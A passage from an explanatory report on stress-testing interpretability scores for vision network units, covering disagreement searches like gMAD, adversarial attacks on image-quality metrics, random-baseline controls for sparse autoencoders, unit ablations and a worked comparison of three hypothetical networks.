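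The table shows rank correlations with human ratings on the newly found images in each round.

| Search | New metric | Best of the nine others |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.633 | 0.814 |
| After one round | 0.818 | 0.730 |
| After two rounds | 0.813 | 0.773 |

Each row uses different images, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the first round clearly helped. The original metric gave high scores to severely darkened pictures. After the first round, for example, the score for one such picture fell from 69 to 52, although that picture was in neither round of training data. The metric also got better at scoring faults from real cameras, and its rank correlation on one dataset rose from 0.403 to 0.523.

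The second round brought no clear improvement, and most of the other metrics did better on the third set of images than on the second. Wang and Ma took this as a sign that their metric was starting to overfit the failures it had been trained on. They also had to limit repeats in the search because different attackers kept finding the same failure.

### Which metrics hold up, and whether failures carry over

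Making small, deliberate changes to an image is a harsher test than searching through existing images. Antsiferova and colleagues tried nine ways of raising the scores of 15 no-reference metrics without improving the pictures, and every metric was vulnerable to some degree. They scaled each metric so that its scores for unaltered images ran from 0 to 1. The average score increase was 0.10 for MANIQA, 0.17 for NIMA and 0.18 for RANK-IQA, but 2.59 for FPR, which estimates what the undistorted picture looked like.

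A metric's robustness depended on the attack. Adding one fixed pattern to every image tended to lower MANIQA's score, but changing each image separately over many steps raised it considerably. CLIP-IQA was usually the most robust to these many-step attacks. The more robust metrics often cropped or resized the image first. The benchmark estimated visible damage with simple metrics such as SSIM and did not have people judge the altered images.

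*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) studied metrics that, like DreamSim, compare two images. Ghildyal and Liu used 12,227 triplets in which all raters agreed which of two distorted pictures was closer to a reference. They then altered the closer picture, almost invisibly, until the metric preferred the other.

They also tested whether 2,726 altered pictures that fooled a version of LPIPS would fool other metrics. The alterations moved pixels slightly, and a stronger version also changed pixel values. The table shows how often each metric changed a choice that had agreed with people's.

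| Metric | Altered to fool this metric | Altered to fool LPIPS, pixels moved | Altered to fool LPIPS, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 24% | 4% | 12% |
| SSIM | 54% | 4% | 26% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | almost 100% | 3% | 11% |
| LPIPS with a different network | 88% | 6% | 43% |
| DISTS | 21% | 6% | 33% |

WaDIQaM-FR was the easiest metric to fool directly but among the least affected by pictures made to fool LPIPS. A second metric can therefore seem unaffected by the first one's failures and still have serious flaws. DISTS was comparatively hard to fool directly, but a third of the stronger LPIPS failures carried over to it.

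This matters for the hypothetical team because DISTS was one of the suggested replacements for DreamSim in a second version of the MIS. DISTS and DreamSim may share some errors. The figures can't be used to estimate how many, because training on photographs cannot change their pixels and Ghildyal and Liu did not test DreamSim.

### Finding units on which predictors disagree

The gMAD search needs only a large collection of items and at least two predictors, so the team could use it on units instead of images. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) had already adapted the search to image classifiers, looking through unlabeled photographs for those on which the classifiers disagreed most. If the 835 networks in the MIS survey were all the size of GoogLeNet, they would contain nearly six million units.

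A program would group units by their ordinary MIS and pick from each group the units that a second predictor scores highest and lowest. For example, two units might both have an MIS of 0.90 but score 0.93 and 0.62 on the DISTS version. Participants would then take the quiz on both units.

| Human accuracy, first unit | Human accuracy, second unit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 64% | The MIS overrates the second unit |
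| 90% | 89% | The DISTS version underrates the second unit |
| 66% | 92% | Both predictors are wrong |

With 30 answers per unit, the difference between two units has a standard error of about 0.10, so a single pair can give a misleading result. Averaging ten pairs per level would reduce the standard error to about 0.03. Testing two predictors at six levels would then require 240 units and 7,200 answers, which would cost about $1,150 at the earlier rate of 16 cents per answer.

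The quiz must be fair to both predictors. If the second predictor covers a unit's whole ranking, the original quiz would favor the MIS, because that quiz and the MIS both use only the extremes of the ranking. The less extreme quiz would be fairer.

The team should repeat the search on units from networks it has trained on the score, because ordinary networks may not contain the errors that training produces. It could use the answers to retune DreamSim, as Wang and Ma did with their metric, but should then exclude those units from the human audit.

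### Controls with known answers

A control is a case in which the team knows beforehand what a good score should show. Work on language models shows why controls are necessary. Heap and colleagues found that automated description scores were similar for many trained and random transformers, although the scores did separate the two for the smallest models, which had 70 million weights. Measures of how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

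A simple measure, the entropy of a direction's activation over different tokens, did separate the trained models from the random ones. It is zero if a direction responds to a single token and three bits if it responds equally to eight. The entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where researchers expect more abstract features, but tended to stay low in the random models. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting a random baseline and some measure of how abstract the features are.

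In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder instead. In some versions, they fixed its directions, or the patterns that activate them, at random values. In another, they let each direction change during training but required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

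| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted autoencoders still learned something, since a direction at a cosine similarity of 0.8 gets 36% of its squared length from training. The results therefore show that these four measures can barely distinguish the trained directions from partly random ones, not that the trained directions are meaningless.

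A test on artificial data supports the concern. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder had found. In the more realistic setting, all four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

The problem also affects image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders on CLIP with an untrained one and random activations. A score abbreviated MS, apparently the MonoScore used in MonoLoss, hardly distinguished the three. Scores that match directions to labelled concepts did distinguish them, but require a dataset labelled with those concepts.

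The MIS calls for its own controls:

- **Shuffled activations.** The team assigns a unit's activations to photographs at random. Neither people nor a predictor can then do better than 50% on average. The MIS should pass because its formula treats the two queries alike, but a more complex predictor fitted to human answers might not.
- **Random strong images.** The team replaces only the strongly activating explanation images with random photographs. In the stripes and clouds example, the predicted probability would fall from 0.92 to about 0.65 if the random photographs had a similarity of 0.25 to both queries. If it stayed near 0.92, almost all of the score would come from the weak images, and people could answer by elimination.
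- **Artificial mixtures.** The team adds the activations of a clear cellphone unit to 84% of those of an equally strong ruler unit. The result is mixed by construction, but its top 200 photographs all show phones. A good predictor should score the pure phone unit higher than the mixture. The MIS would probably do little better than chance.
- **Untrained networks.** Their MIS is above 0.5, perhaps correctly, so the right comparison is human accuracy on the same units, which would cost about $400 for 84 of them.

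### Switching units off

The controls test whether a score reflects clarity, but a clear unit may still do nothing. To find out, the team can replace the unit's activation with a constant and measure

effect of the unit = loss with the constant − ordinary loss.

The constant should be the unit's average activation, not zero. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. Setting the activation to zero would lower the next layer's input by about 10, which might damage the network's answers even though the unit carries almost no information. Using the average of 5.0 would change the input by at most 0.2.

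The measured effect of removing a unit also depends on the choice of photographs. A unit that helps only with zebras can affect about 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so removing it would lower overall accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The team should therefore also measure the effect on photographs that activate the unit. Tests on ordinary photographs cannot show the role of units that are inactive on them, like those in one network that Geirhos and colleagues altered.

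A small effect from switching off a unit does not prove that the network doesn't use it. If three units all detect stripes, the network may lose almost no accuracy when one is switched off. Switching off similar units together would reveal this. The team could also keep the high-scoring units and fix all the others at their averages. If the network relies mainly on the high-scoring units, it should still classify many photographs correctly; otherwise, its accuracy should fall sharply.

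Altering a unit can show whether its role matches people's description. If people say a unit detects stripes, the team can set it to the activation it has for a zebra while the network processes a photograph of a horse. If they are right, the predicted probability of "zebra" should rise. The team also needs to make equally large changes to randomly chosen units for comparison, because partly random autoencoders did as well as trained ones at making targeted changes in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues.

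### Reading the results for three networks

Suppose the team trains three versions of its network, and all three reach an average score of 0.97. In the table, the human audit is the less extreme quiz on a random sample of units. The ablation effect is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the team fixes the highest-scoring tenth of the units at their average activations. The control score is the MIS when random photographs replace the strong explanation images.

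| Network | Score | Human audit | Ablation effect | Control score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.85 | 70% | 12 | 0.60 | Baseline |
| A | 0.97 | 82% | 11 | 0.61 | Probably a real gain |
| B | 0.97 | 83% | 1 | 0.60 | Many clear units do little |
| C | 0.97 | 86% | 12 | 0.90 | People can answer by elimination |

Network A improved on the quiz, its clearest units still matter to its answers, and its score depends on the strong images. The team should check whether its units have become simple color or texture detectors, and then send the network to the final audit.

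Network B probably has units that look interpretable but contribute little to its answers. However, these units could be near-duplicates that compensate for one another when one is switched off, so the team should switch off groups of similar units together before rejecting the network. If accuracy still hardly falls, the team should test how well people can interpret the units that contribute most to the network's answers, since those may be no clearer than before.

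Network C has the best audit result, but its improvement is the least convincing because its weakly activating photographs have become so alike that most of the answers can be guessed from their similarity. The clicking and description tasks would reveal this.

A team that relied on the score and the quiz would have approved all three networks and ranked C first.

### What a search can miss

A search for disagreement cannot find errors that all the predictors share. Every version of the MIS that uses only the extremes of the ranking would give the phone-and-ruler mixture a high score, so gMAD would never select it. The team would find that unit only by building it deliberately or adding a predictor that covers more of the ranking.

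Failing to find a counterexample is also only weak evidence that a predictor is accurate. Wang and Simoncelli note that their method can disprove a metric but cannot prove it correct. A search that changes pixels step by step can also stop at a mild failure when a much worse one exists. gMAD avoids this problem by checking every item in the collection, but it cannot find failures outside it.

Fixing one failure can leave another unfixed. Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, studied ways to clean an image before a metric scores it. Methods designed to remove added noise did not work against changes in color, so the team trained a separate filter on recolored pictures. Netflix's correction to VMAF was also incomplete.

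The same could happen with interpretability. If the team adds less extreme queries to the training loss, units may become clear at those activation levels and stay mixed at others. If it penalizes units that have no effect, the network may give the clear-looking units a small effect on its output while still relying mostly on the mixed ones. After each repair, the team should repeat all the earlier tests and run a new search with a different predictor. *Troubleshooting Blind Image Quality Models in the Wild* (2021) also retrains the competing metrics on their own failures, so that they are more likely to expose new weaknesses in the next round.
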